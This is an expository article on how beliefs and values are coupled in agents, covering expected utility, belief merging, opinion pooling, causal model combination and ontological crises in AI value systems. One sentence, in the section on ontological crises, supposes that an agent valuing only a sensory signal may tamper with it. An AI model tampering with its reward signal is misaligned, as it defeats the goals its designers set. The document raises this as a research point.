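# Whether inconsistent world models carry inconsistent values: how beliefs and values are coupled in reasoning agents

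## What it means for world models and values to be inconsistent

In economics, philosophy and AI research, an agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions, such as a person, an animal, a company, a robot or a piece of software. Most theories divide an agent's inner workings into beliefs, which represent how things are, and values, which rank possible outcomes. This division becomes awkward when beliefs conflict. A person may hold two world models that cannot both be true, and each may come with different values. Two people who must act together may also have conflicting models and values, as may a machine that learned from people who disagreed. Reconciling the models may bring the values into agreement, leave them as far apart as before, or leave one set of values without a clear meaning. The outcome depends on which of several kinds of connection links the values to the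 beliefs.

### World models

A world model is an agent's internal representation of how things are and what follows from what, which the agent uses to predict and plan. The idea goes back at least to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms survive by holding "working models" of the physical world. An animal with such a model can try out an action in imagination before risking it. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) reports no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. Some researchers use the term for a compact representation that helps an agent understand its present situation, and others use it for a system that simulates possible futures. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) covers both uses. It defines a world model as any learned representation of an environment's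 structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower, more exact definition. A world model is an approximation, with bounded error, of the probability that each action in each state of the environment leads to each possible next state. For example, if the reservoir stands at nine metres and the gates stay shut, the probability that the water tops the wall might be 0.9.

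Richens and colleagues also proved that any agent competent enough at multi-step goals must have learned such a table, even if no one built one into it. In their proof, the agent repeatedly chooses between two incompatible sub-goals. Because the agent is competent, each choice reveals which sub-goal is easier to reach, and enough choices determine the probabilities. The original proof assumed that the agent sees the whole state of its environment, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes that assumption. An observer can recover the agent's world model from its behaviour this way only if they already know its goal, just as recovering the goal requires knowing the world model.

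### Credence, utility and expected utility

Beliefs come in degrees. A credence is the probability that an agent gives to a claim, so someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain is somewhat more confident of rain than of dry weather. A utility function represents an agent's values by assigning each outcome a number for how good the agent considers it. An agent can give its highest utility to a stranger's rescue, so utilities need not be selfish.

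Expected utility theory joins the two sets of numbers. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability given the act:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

The sum runs over all outcomes o, P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of o. On this theory, a rational agent picks the act with the highest total.

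The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The walker's credence in rain is 0.6. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has 0, and staying dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it, even though the outcomes are ranked in the same order. Utilities therefore measure how much better one outcome is than another, and two agents who rank outcomes the same way can still have different values. Doubling every utility, or adding the same constant to all of them, doesn't change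 what the walker should do, so two agents whose utilities differ only in that way have the same preferences.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) treats expected utility as the prevailing account of instrumental rationality but lists four challenges to it: infinite value, goods that resist comparison, probabilities too vague for a single number, and aversion to risk. Real people also often depart from it. Expected utility is still the natural place to start, because beliefs and values enter the formula as separate inputs, P and U, so we can change one and see how the result changes. As the encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* explains, the theory is concerned with how an agent's attitudes cohere, not with which desires are appropriate or which beliefs are reasonable.

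### Terminal and instrumental values

People want many things only as a means to something else. A terminal value is something an agent values for its own sake (philosophers more often call this an "intrinsic value"). An instrumental value is something the agent values because its world model connects that thing to something else it values.

Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of someone whose sister has pneumonia. Her survival has utility 1 and her death 0. She survives with probability 0.9 if given penicillin and 0.3 if not, so the expected utilities of treating and not treating her are 0.9 and 0.3. The sibling strongly wants to give her penicillin. If the sibling came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, they would want to keep it away from her instead, though their utility function would be unchanged. In Yudkowsky's analysis, instrumental values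 reside in the probabilities, so they change when factual beliefs change.

Instrumental values are also shortcuts. A planner who wants chocolate from a shop soon wants to get into the car, without working out each time how that leads to chocolate. But the shortcut is only useful while getting into the car does lead to chocolate, so the planner wouldn't wreck the car to get inside. People lose sight of the difference between instrumental and final values because ordinary language uses the same verb for both: "I want to save my sister" and "I want to give her penicillin." Tracing a want to its source can also take work. Someone who wants to ban guns to cut crime may regard lower crime as a final end, when on reflection they care about crime because it ruins lives.

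### How two world models can be incompatible

The simplest way for two world models to be inconsistent is for them to contradict each other. For example, a dam's gates might work in one model but be rusted shut in the other. At least one model is wrong, and inspecting the gates will show which.

Two models can also give different probabilities to the same claim. If one forecast gives a flood a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, they do not strictly contradict each other, since each is compatible with both a flood and a dry spring. But a coherent agent cannot hold both numbers as its credence in the same claim at the same time. Flat contradiction is the extreme case, where the credences are 1 and 0. An agent that updates by the ordinary rules of probability can move from 0.1 to 0.9 on good evidence, but no evidence will move it from 0.

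Mismatched concepts cause a different difficulty. Zhu points out that models may represent different parts of the world at different levels of abstraction, depending on what is useful for prediction and decisions. That alone is harmless, just as a road map and a geological map of the same valley can both be good maps. But an engineer's model of the valley might contain flow rates, water pressure and the height of the wall, while a villager might divide years into good and bad, where a bad year may bring high water, blight or a feud. The villager's credence that this will be a bad year neither agrees nor disagrees with anything in the engineer's model, because the two have different ontologies, or sets of concepts in which they express their beliefs. Someone has to translate between the models before comparing them, and several translations may be equally good.

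### Conflicting acts and conflicting ends

Values can seem to conflict when they do not. For example, a dam operator must decide whether to open the gates. A flood would do 100 units of damage. Opening the gates would do 20, through lost water and wet fields downstream, but would certainly prevent the flood. The operator can choose between two world models, A and B, which put the probability of a flood if the gates stay shut at 0.9 and 0.1 respectively.

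| | Expected utility of opening | Expected utility of keeping shut | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (flood 0.9) | −20 | 0.9 × −100 = −90 | Open |
| Model B (flood 0.1) | −20 | 0.1 × −100 = −10 | Keep shut |

Two operators, one with each model, would give opposite orders, and each might call the other reckless or indifferent to the farmers. Their preferences over acts conflict only because they disagree about the river; they have the same utility function, and so the same terminal values. If they came to share a credence, they would agree on what to do, whatever the shared number was. Even a crude form of pooling (combining several probability distributions into one by a formula) would be enough. The average of their two probabilities is 0.5, which makes keeping the gates shut worth −50, so both operators would open them.

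The size of a disagreement about facts is a poor guide to whether it will change what people decide. Opening is better whenever the probability of a flood is above 0.2, because 20 is a fifth of 100. Two operators with credences of 0.9 and 0.3 therefore give the same order, while two with credences of 0.21 and 0.19 give opposite orders.

Now suppose a third operator accepts model A in full, but cares about a spawning ground below the dam that the released water would destroy, so that opening the gates costs 95 by this operator's lights. Keeping them shut is worth −90 and opening is worth −95, so the gates stay shut. No rain gauge will settle the dispute between this operator and the first. They agree about the river and differ about what matters, provided that the spawning ground matters to the third operator for its own sake. (If it matters only for the sake of next year's catch, the two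 may turn out to disagree about fish.)

Agreement over acts can be just as misleading, because two agents can choose the same act with different beliefs and values. An operator who accepts model B but assigns a flood a utility of −1,000 gets an expected utility of −100 for shut gates and −20 for open ones, and so opens them. The first operator also opens them, but with a different credence and a different utility function. *Managing Values in Science* (Winsberg 2024), a paper on scientific advice, gives the example of someone about to cross a road who asks a companion whether there is time before a truck arrives. A bare yes or no mixes the companion's estimate of the truck's speed with the companion's view of how bad it would be to get hit. Winsberg accepts that beliefs and values are conceptually distinct but argues that people can hardly ever separate them in practice, even in their own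 minds.

### Four forms of coupling

Belief-value coupling is any link by which a change in an agent's beliefs changes its values, or the reverse. The dam example shows the most familiar form, in which the agent computes values from beliefs. The operator's wish to open the gates is an output of the formula, so it must change when the credence changes. An agent whose instrumental values did not respond to new facts would be defective. Terminal values do not change in this form of coupling.

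Values can depend on a world model in a deeper way, because an agent defines them in that model's terms. An agent that assigns a value of −100 to a flood can apply that value only if its model contains floods. If a new model tracks only the volume of water passing each point of the valley, the agent can't apply the value until someone decides how much water, and where, makes a flood. That decision affects the terminal value itself, and better evidence about the river doesn't settle it, since the new model may already be more accurate than the old one in every respect.

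Wishes can also influence beliefs. An operator who will have to answer for the lost water may drift towards model B because it is more comfortable. By the standards of expected utility this is a mistake, because the loss from opening the gates is already in the formula as −20 and the operator counts it again by shading the probability. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. On the usual view, it is noise added to an otherwise clean separation of beliefs, values and a rule for choosing. *Human decision processes are not well factored* (2023), from the AI company Conjecture, rejects that view because it needs a new correction for every bias that psychologists find. It proposes instead that beliefs, values and the rule for choosing are mixed together from the start, and that a person who wants clearly defined beliefs and values has to work to build them, one area at a time. The essay supports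 this with an everyday example, a colleague's criticism of a pet idea, rather than with data. But if it is right, "the same person with different beliefs" may not describe anybody.

Finally, an outside process can change beliefs and values together without either affecting the other, as training does in AI systems. A language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text and produces more of it. It consists largely of weights, which are the adjustable strengths of the connections in its network. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, and reinforcement learning rewards the outputs its designers want and penalises those they do not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes both as refining a model that has already taken in a broad base of information, by adjusting its weights. A written chain of thought is the series of intermediate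 steps a model produces on the way to an answer, and producing it does not change the weights. In those steps, a model can derive a judgment about what to do from facts it has just written down, much as the dam operator does. Training can change both beliefs and values without any such derivation. The network has no separate parts for P and U, so a developer who trains a model to accept a new fact adjusts weights on which its judgments of good and bad may also depend, and the procedure itself does not confine the change to that fact.

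## When incompatible world models can be merged

We first consider beliefs apart from values. Logicians, statisticians and computer scientists have devised many ways to turn two bodies of belief that cannot both be true into one consistent body of belief. Some methods build a new model from pieces of the old ones, but this often fails or loses information. Others keep both models whole and divide credence between them, which works far more often but has its own requirements.

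### Merging beliefs in logic

A simple way to deal with contradictory sources is to collect all their sentences and discard only enough to make the rest consistent. The result is a maximal consistent subset, meaning that putting back any discarded sentence would make it inconsistent. There are usually several such subsets, because dropping either side of a contradiction removes it. A cautious reasoner accepts only what follows from each of them.

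This method is sensitive to wording, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* explains. Suppose an engineer writes two sentences, "the pump works" and "the valve is open", and an inspector writes that the valve is shut. Merging them means discarding one of the valve sentences, but the pump sentence stays either way. If the engineer had instead written the single sentence "the pump works and the valve is open", discarding it would also discard the claim that the pump works, even though the engineer's beliefs would be the same. The method also ignores how many sources hold a view. If three of four medical experts consider a vaccine effective in people over 65 and the fourth does not, some subsets contain one opinion and some the other, so the cautious reasoner accepts neither.

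Belief merging, as the computer scientists Konieczny and Pino Pérez developed it from 1998, avoids both problems. The merged beliefs must satisfy a set of integrity constraints, which are conditions imposed from outside, such as a law or a budget. The result must be consistent whenever the constraints are. It must also depend on the content of the beliefs and not their wording, keep everything if the sources don't conflict, and favour neither of two sources over the other. A common way to meet these requirements is to list every complete description of the situation that the constraints allow, measure each one's distance from each source by counting the claims on which they differ, and keep the description with the smallest total distance.

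A famous puzzle shows why merging needs something like this. Three judges must decide whether a contract forbade an act (p) and whether the defendant did it (q). By law, the defendant is liable exactly when p and q are both true.

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In the discursive dilemma, each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts p, a majority accepts q, and a majority rejects "p and q". The court could vote on p and q separately and deduce that the defendant is liable, or vote on liability directly and find that the defendant is not liable.

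Replacing majority voting with a more sophisticated voting rule doesn't help. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Franz Dietrich and Christian List proved in 2007 that when propositions are as closely connected as they are here, a rule can meet four modest conditions only by copying the opinions of one fixed judge. The rule must accept any consistent judgments as input, return a complete and consistent verdict, respect unanimity, and settle each proposition using only the votes on that proposition. A court that wants everyone's opinion to count must therefore give up one of these conditions, and courts usually give up the last by no longer treating the propositions one at a time.

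Merging by distance does so. The law allows four descriptions of the case, and three of them are the judges' own opinions. Each judge's opinion differs from each of the other two on two claims, so its total distance is 4. The fourth description, in which p and q are both false, has a total distance of 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. The three opinions tie, so the court can conclude only that at least one of p and q is true. This conclusion is consistent but doesn't settle whether the defendant is liable.

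Some merging rules minimise the largest distance to any one source instead of the total distance. If two friends want to give someone a book and a dinner and a third wants to give neither, minimising the total means giving both, while minimising the largest distance means giving just one, which disappoints everyone equally. That compromise may be fair for presents, but the same rule works badly for facts. If two inspectors report that both pumps work and a third reports that neither does, the merged result is that exactly one pump works, which all three inspectors deny.

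### Linear and geometric pooling

Credences allow for finer compromises than yes and no. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, review the main formulas. They have panels of experts chiefly in mind, but they also mention a single person whose different "selves" disagree about whether mountaineering is safe. Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the probabilities that the parties give to each event A:

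P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A)

Geometric pooling multiplies probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight:

P(ω) = c × P₁(ω)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(ω)^wₙ

ω is a possible world, one complete way things could be. The weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, and the constant c makes the probabilities of all worlds sum to 1.

Linear pooling sets the group's credence in each event using only the members' credences in that event. With more than two possible worlds, it is the only kind of rule that does this and also respects unanimity. Averaging lets people with credences treat propositions one at a time without letting one person decide the outcome, which the judges could not do.

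However, averaging distorts the relations between events. Suppose two experts each consider X and Y independent, meaning that learning about one wouldn't change their probability for the other. The first expert gives each event a probability of 0.9, and so gives "X and Y" 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The second gives each event 0.1, and so gives "X and Y" 0.01. An equal linear pool gives X and Y 0.5 each and gives "X and Y" (0.81 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.41, rather than the 0.25 it would be if they were still independent. In the pool, X is therefore strong evidence for Y, even though both experts consider the events independent.

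The order of pooling and learning also matters. If both experts learn that X is true, they keep their credences of 0.9 and 0.1 in Y, and the average is 0.5. If they pool first and then learn X, the pooled credence in Y becomes 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82. Dietrich and List point out that anyone who controls when a group learns something could use this difference to steer the group's opinion.

Geometric pooling closes the gap. When people learn a piece of evidence, they multiply the probability of each world by L(ω), the probability of that evidence in that world, and then rescale. If two experts do this before they pool, L enters the formula twice, raised to the power of w₁ and then of w₂. Since the weights sum to 1, the result is a single L:

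(P₁L)^w₁ × (P₂L)^w₂ = P₁^w₁ × P₂^w₂ × L

The experts would get the same product if they pooled first and then multiplied by L. In the example, geometric pooling gives each of the four combinations of X and Y a probability of 0.25, so X and Y stay independent, and the pooled probability of Y is 0.5 whether the experts learn X before or after pooling. Geometric pooling does not preserve every independence in larger problems, and Dietrich and List doubt that a good rule should, since two events may be independent by accident. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) proposes the weaker requirement that pooling preserve a particular way of splitting the problem into independent parts. Geometric pooling meets this requirement because multiplying distributions that all factor into the same parts gives a distribution that factors the same way.

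But the geometric pool depends on how finely the experts divide up the possibilities. Suppose two experts agree that a harvest will fail with probability 0.5. One puts 0.4 on drought and 0.1 on pests, and the other does the reverse. Pooling over three outcomes (drought, pests, no failure) gives 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5. These sum to 0.9, so after rescaling the probability of failure is 0.4 / 0.9, or about 0.44. Pooling over just failure and no failure would have given 0.5. Linear pooling doesn't have this problem, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) notes that no formula avoids both problems unless it copies one expert.

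Geometric pooling also gives every party a veto, because if one party assigns a world zero probability, the whole product for that world is zero. If each party rules out what the other considers possible, every world's product is zero and the formula gives 0/0. This happens in a direct contradiction, such as the one over whether the dam's gates work. Dietrich and List therefore restrict the method to people who rule nothing out.

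Linear and geometric pooling can also describe what happens inside a single AI system. A language model's last step is usually to score each possible next word and convert the scores into probabilities. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) treats the network as a group of subagents, each with its own probabilities. If the final scores are a weighted sum of the subagents' scores, the network's output is exactly their geometric pool. A linear pool would amount to picking one subagent at random and sampling the next word from its probabilities.

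The right formula for combining probabilities depends on the information behind them. Dietrich and List favour geometric pooling when everyone has the same information and interprets it differently. If people have separate evidence, they should multiply their probabilities without taking a root, because the group knows more than any member does. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives the example of two models that examine a case, one from an image and the other from the accompanying text. Each starts from a probability of 0.5 and reaches 0.8 on its own evidence. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given the truth, the correct combined probability is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94, whereas averaging would give 0.8.

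Averaging is correct when exactly one of several alternatives applies and nobody knows which. Suppose a claim about "Cambridge" is true with probability 0.3 if it refers to the English city and 0.8 if it refers to the one in Massachusetts. If the two readings are equally likely, the claim is true with probability 0.55. Tammet and colleagues derived such results for a range of rules and checked them in simulations of at least 100,000 rounds each. They also proved that, for any two reports, averaging, geometric pooling and multiplying all give results on the same side of 0.5. The choice between these formulas therefore doesn't affect a decision that depends on whether something is more likely than not, though it can change a decision with a higher or lower threshold.

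### Parts that agree without forming a whole

In the cases so far, the parties disagreed about something. Beliefs can also be consistent wherever anyone compares them, even though no possible world makes them all true.

Three observers each watch a different pair of lamps from a red, a green and a blue one. Each finds that exactly one lamp in the pair is on at any time, and that each lamp is on half the time. No two observers contradict each other. The two who watch the green lamp, for instance, agree on how often it is on. But no joint description of the three lamps fits all three reports. If the red lamp is on, the green one must be off, so the blue one must be on, which contradicts the report that red and blue always differ. Assigning probabilities to the lamps' joint states doesn't help. At least two of the three lamps are always in the same state, so at most two of the three pairs can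 differ at once. The probabilities that the pairs differ therefore sum to at most 2 in any joint description, but the reports require 3. A compromise that treats the pairs equally can have each pair differ at most two thirds of the time, which contradicts every observer.

*The problem of quantum correlations and the totalitarian principle* (2019) traces the example to the mathematician Ernst Specker, who told it as a parable about an over-protective Assyrian prophet. The example needs three variables because any two can be given a joint description, as *Quantum realism and quantum surrealism* (2012) points out. It also needs reports on all three pairs, because with only the red–green and green–blue reports, we could fix the green lamp and set each of the others to its opposite. The third report closes a loop. *On monogamy of non-locality and macroscopic averages* (2014) restates a theorem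 of Vorob'ev that parts which agree wherever they overlap can always be combined into a whole if the pattern of overlaps has no loops. If there is a loop, some sets of parts that agree on their overlaps cannot be combined. *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings* (2020) derives this theorem and a similar one about database tables from a single general result.

Quantum physics has real examples, though they involve at least four variables. Abramsky (2020), in *Contextuality*, stresses that what people directly observe in these cases is never inconsistent. The same could happen in a mind made of fragments, which are bodies of belief that are each consistent and each guide action in some situations. Every two fragments might be compatible even though no single world model could contain them all.

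### Combining causal models

Someone deciding how to intervene in the world also needs to know what causes what, and probabilities alone don't determine that. In *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern (2020) consider a policymaker whose experts each supply a causal model. Such a model consists of variables, each with an equation that determines its value from the values of its direct causes. To predict the effect of an intervention, the policymaker replaces a variable's equation with a chosen value and works out the resulting values of the other variables.

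Two models are fully compatible in their sense if, for each variable that both try to explain, the models allow the same values and one model is at least as informative as the other. That requires three things of the more detailed model:

- The variable's direct causes in the simpler model are also its nearest causes in the detailed one, skipping any variables that the simpler model lacks.
- Outside influences reach the variable only through those causes.
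- If someone sets all the other shared variables to any values they like, both models give this variable the same value.

A looser version requires the models to match only when factors missing from one of them stay at their default values. The merged model takes each variable's equation from whichever model describes that variable in more detail.

For example, one expert on domestic violence thinks that violence leads victims to call the police, which leads to arrests. Another thinks that violence leads directly to arrests, which affect later violence through formal and informal sanctions. These models may be compatible, since "directly" may mean only that the second expert left out the phone call. If their equations match, then in the merged model violence leads to calls, calls lead to arrests, and arrests lead to sanctions, which affect later violence. Alrajeh and colleagues proved that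 such a merger preserves every conclusion that either model supports about its own variables. The merged model can also predict the effect of changing variables from both models at once, which neither expert could do alone.

Two experts' models of famine can't be merged. One expert thinks that political conflict causes famine only by reducing crop yields. The other thinks that conflict causes famine directly and has no effect on yields. If conflict changes while yields are held fixed, famine stays the same in the first model but can change in the second. Neither model is a more detailed version of the other, so no merger exists.

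Even then, the conflict may affect only part of the models. Alrajeh and colleagues compare two accounts of how prisoners become radicalised, one for a prison in Pennsylvania and one for prisons in Texas. Both attribute radicalisation to disorder, weak boundaries between the prison and radical groups outside, and missionary leaders among the inmates. But one attributes the disorder to corruption and lax management, and the other to overcrowding and deprivation. A policymaker can split the models into parts, merge the parts about boundaries, and act on those while the causes of disorder remain in dispute. The experts may not actually disagree, since each may have studied only some of the causes. *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas* (2020) uses information about what each expert was studying to distinguish conflicts from omissions.

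Bradley, Dietrich and List had earlier proved that no rule can merge every set of causal models while satisfying several reasonable demands. Alrajeh and colleagues avoid this impossibility result partly by not merging incompatible models. They also assume that two experts who use the same variable mean the same thing by it.

### Keeping both models as weighted hypotheses

If two models cannot become one, an agent can form a Bayesian mixture by treating them as rival hypotheses and giving each a weight equal to its credence that the model is right. The agent doesn't contradict itself, because it doesn't believe both models. It has a single set of credences, which also covers the question of which model is right.

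Alrajeh and colleagues do this with the famine models. They add a third expert, who thinks that corruption feeds political conflict. This expert's model is compatible with the view that conflict causes famine directly. The policymaker's initial confidence in the three experts is 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5. Alrajeh and colleagues treat these values as independent, rule out combinations in which incompatible models are both right, and rescale. This gives a probability of 0.14 that only the first expert is right, 0.32 that only the second is, 0.21 that only the third is, and 0.32 that the second and third both are. A measure that works only if conflict causes famine by some route other than crop yields therefore has a probability of about 0.86 of being worth considering, even though the dispute is unsettled.

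A mixture's predictions use the same formula as a linear pool, but its weights change with evidence. Each model's weight goes up or down according to how probable that model made what actually happened:

new weight of model k = w_k × P_k(evidence) / Σ w_j × P_j(evidence)

This explains the odd behaviour of the two experts with credences of 0.9 and 0.1. If X happens, the weight of the expert who expected it rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The mixture's credence in Y is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, the same as when we pooled first and then learned X. X is evidence for Y because it is evidence about which expert to trust. Averaging after both experts have learned X gives 0.5 only because it leaves the weights unchanged. The loss of independence is therefore not a defect if exactly one expert is right.

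In the dam example, an equal mixture gives a flood a probability of 0.5, as the simple average did, so the operator should open the gates. The weights need not be equal or exact. If w is the weight of the more alarming model, the probability of a flood is 0.9w + 0.1(1 − w), which exceeds the threshold of 0.2 whenever w is more than one eighth. The operator can therefore act without deciding which model is true, and can still use later evidence to find out. If a reading upstream is three times as likely under the alarming model as under the other, the alarming model's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If the reading affects the probability of a flood only by changing the models' weights, that probability rises to 0.7.

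The models don't supply their own weights. An agent might base the weights on past accuracy, on the quality of each model's evidence or on trust in its source. Dietrich and List show that weights that vary from event to event, such as trusting one forecaster about rain and another about gates, can produce probabilities that don't add up. A more thorough approach is to treat the experts' opinions as evidence and estimate how likely they would be to hold those opinions in each possible world. Dietrich and List doubt that anyone could usually make this estimate, or that a group could agree on it. A model given zero weight also stays at zero whatever the evidence, as with any credence of zero.

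A mixture also needs a shared space of possibilities, since the agent can average two probabilities only if they are probabilities of the same thing. Pettigrew (2022) examines groups whose members have credences about different sets of propositions, which may overlap only slightly or not at all. He finds few proposals for pooling such opinions, rejects four of them and offers his own. In the example of the engineer and the villager, the agent cannot combine water levels with bad years, whatever weights it chooses, until someone translates between them.

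## Values defined in the terms of one model

Translation between models matters even more when someone's values depend on it. If the villager wants above all to avoid bad years and then accepts the engineer's model, which has no concept of a bad year, the villager can no longer tell which outcomes to aim for.

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. In one of his examples, an agent's goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and its programmers defined that goal by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model of physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all. Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological crisis in humans*, describes a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house and has a world model made up of everyday objects. A prankster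 replaces that model with one based on modern particle physics. The program crashes because its utility function is defined over objects such as coins and furniture but now receives particles as input.

It is less clear that people go through such crises. The entry *ontological crisis* on the forum LessWrong gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and whose goals become obsolete or even meaningless. Dai considers this a mild case at most, because a world of selves, other people and inert matter differs little from the same world with gods added, whereas a world of particles differs enormously from both. But judging the severity of a crisis by how many concepts survive can be misleading. A believer whose only aim was to please God loses just one concept, but no longer has any basis for preferring one outcome to another.

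An agent could avoid the problem if its utility function depended only on its sensory inputs, since those stay the same whatever the agent thinks causes them. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory. People build agents to change the world, and an agent that values only a signal may tamper with it.

### Carrying a goal into a new ontology

De Blanc's alternative is to build a dictionary between the two ontologies from their structure alone, and to translate the utility function with it. Each ontology must be a finite state model. This is a list of possible hidden states, with the probability that each action leads from one state to another and the probability of each observation in each state. Both models must have the same actions and observations. The method then has four steps:

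1. Choose a map φ from new states to old ones. The map may be uncertain, so a new state can correspond to one old state with probability 0.5 and to another with probability 0.5. Choose a second map in the opposite direction.
2. Score how well each model can stand in for the other. Take a state of the new model, translate it into the old one, predict the result of an action there, and translate the prediction back. It should be close to what the new model predicts directly. Do the same starting from the old model, and compare the predicted observations too. The score adds up all the mismatches, using a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another (the Kullback–Leibler divergence).
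3. Adjust both maps in small steps until no small change improves the score. Repeat from several random starting points and keep the best result.
4. Give each new state s the average utility of the old states it corresponds to: U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U_old(o), where the sum runs over the old states o.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. The agent can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The table below shows the best map after ten runs. The last column applies the same map to a goal that de Blanc did not try, standing on the second of the four old squares.

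| New square | Corresponding old square | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was old square 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, which is the answer de Blanc hoped for. An agent that wanted the second square would still go to the second square and value the new middle square half as much.

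The dictionary is less accurate than this success suggests. A step right from new square 2 leads to new square 3. To predict this with the dictionary, we translate new square 2 into old square 2, step right to old square 3, and translate back. This gives new square 4 with probability 0.715 and the correct answer, new square 3, with probability only 0.283. De Blanc's remark that a round trip between the ontologies nearly recovers the starting point is roughly right for the old squares, each of which returns to itself with probability 0.85 or more. But the middle square of the new corridor returns to itself with probability only 0.276, because a model with four states can't distinguish five squares. The agent's goal survived because it lay at an end of the corridor, where the sensors identify the square.

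De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and admits that it would be too slow for large ontologies. The score could be defined in many other ways, since no principle determines how much a mismatch in observations should count relative to a mismatch in movements. The search also found several locally best maps, so an agent's values could depend on which random starting points its program tried.

The old utility function does not distinguish between "the right end" and "three steps from the left end", because in a corridor of four squares they are the same place. In a corridor of five they are different places, and the function does not determine which one the agent values. De Blanc finds the right end the most plausible translation, but accepts that someone might defend the square next to it. The right end scores better because the agent can see it, but what an agent wants may have little to do with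 what it can see.

De Blanc expected that in practice programmers would give an agent credences over many ontologies and translate its utility function into each one before switching it on. This would extend the Bayesian mixture to values, because the agent could evaluate an act under every hypothesis it takes seriously. But each translation would involve the same arbitrary choices, and the agent would add the results as if they were on one scale.

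According to Dai, people instead keep their everyday ontology and values, and add rules of thumb for using physics in particular tasks. A doctor can use a scanner without deciding which patterns of particles amount to pain. Dai expects this approach to fail in a future where minds exist in many copies or merge into groups. Dai also thinks there may be no translation of human values into physics that is principled enough for people to accept.

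One reader of Dai's post replied that people already have a translation, because one process in the brain turns the physical world into everyday concepts and another turns those concepts into value judgments. Running the two in sequence gives values over the physical world. This is a good answer for cases the first process can classify, but it doesn't help with a copied mind, which might be one person or two, because the process has never had to classify one.

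### Preferences inside partial models

De Blanc's method starts with a complete utility function, which people may not have. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that organisms evolved a great many mechanisms throughout the body, each a proxy for fitness in some respect, rather than a single utility function or a separate module for values. If so, a person's values may be scattered over many small models from the start.

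Stuart Armstrong, who worked on AI safety at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, built a theory on a similar idea. In *Partial preferences and models*, he divides the variables that describe the world into foreground variables Y, which a person is currently thinking about, and background variables Z, which the person takes to be irrelevant. A partial preference is a judgment that y⁺ is better than y⁻ for every value of the background:

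(y⁺, z) is better than (y⁻, z) for all z in Z

For example, someone deciding whether to walk or run home might consider how tired they are and whether a friend is waiting. Sweden's GDP, the number of deaths from malaria and the position of the Voyager 2 spacecraft are all in the background, Z. These facts are irrelevant only within a normal range. If Voyager 2 were about to land on the walker, its position would be a reason to run. Z therefore contains expectations about the world, and a preference that holds under those expectations may not hold if they are wrong. Armstrong later replaced the definition with a preorder, a ranking that may leave some pairs of outcomes uncompared, which is more general but further from how people think.

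Some partial preferences depend on mistaken beliefs. If someone wants to date a particular person because they wrongly expect it to make them happy and respected, Armstrong would keep the preferences for happiness and respect and drop the preference for dating that person. This applies the familiar distinction between terminal and instrumental values to each small model separately.

Armstrong wants to combine all of a person's partial preferences into one utility function. Each preference has a weight, which represents both how much better the preferred outcome is and how much the person cares about getting it. Armstrong accepts that the two could differ in other agents. His first method was to turn each preference into a small utility function, normalise these functions to a common scale, and add them up. A preference for A over B with weight 1 adds half a point to A and subtracts half a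 point from B.

His own counterexample has five outcomes and five preferences of weight 1: A over B, B over C, A over C, B over D, and B over E. A gains half a point twice, for a total of 1. B gains half a point three times and loses it once, which also comes to 1. So the method makes A and B equally good, although the only preference between them is for A. If the person also preferred B to a sixth outcome F, B would overtake A. An outcome can score higher just because the person has compared it with many poor alternatives. The method also counts some information twice. The preferences for A over B and for B over C put A one point above C. Adding the preference for A over C, which those two already imply, doubles the gap.

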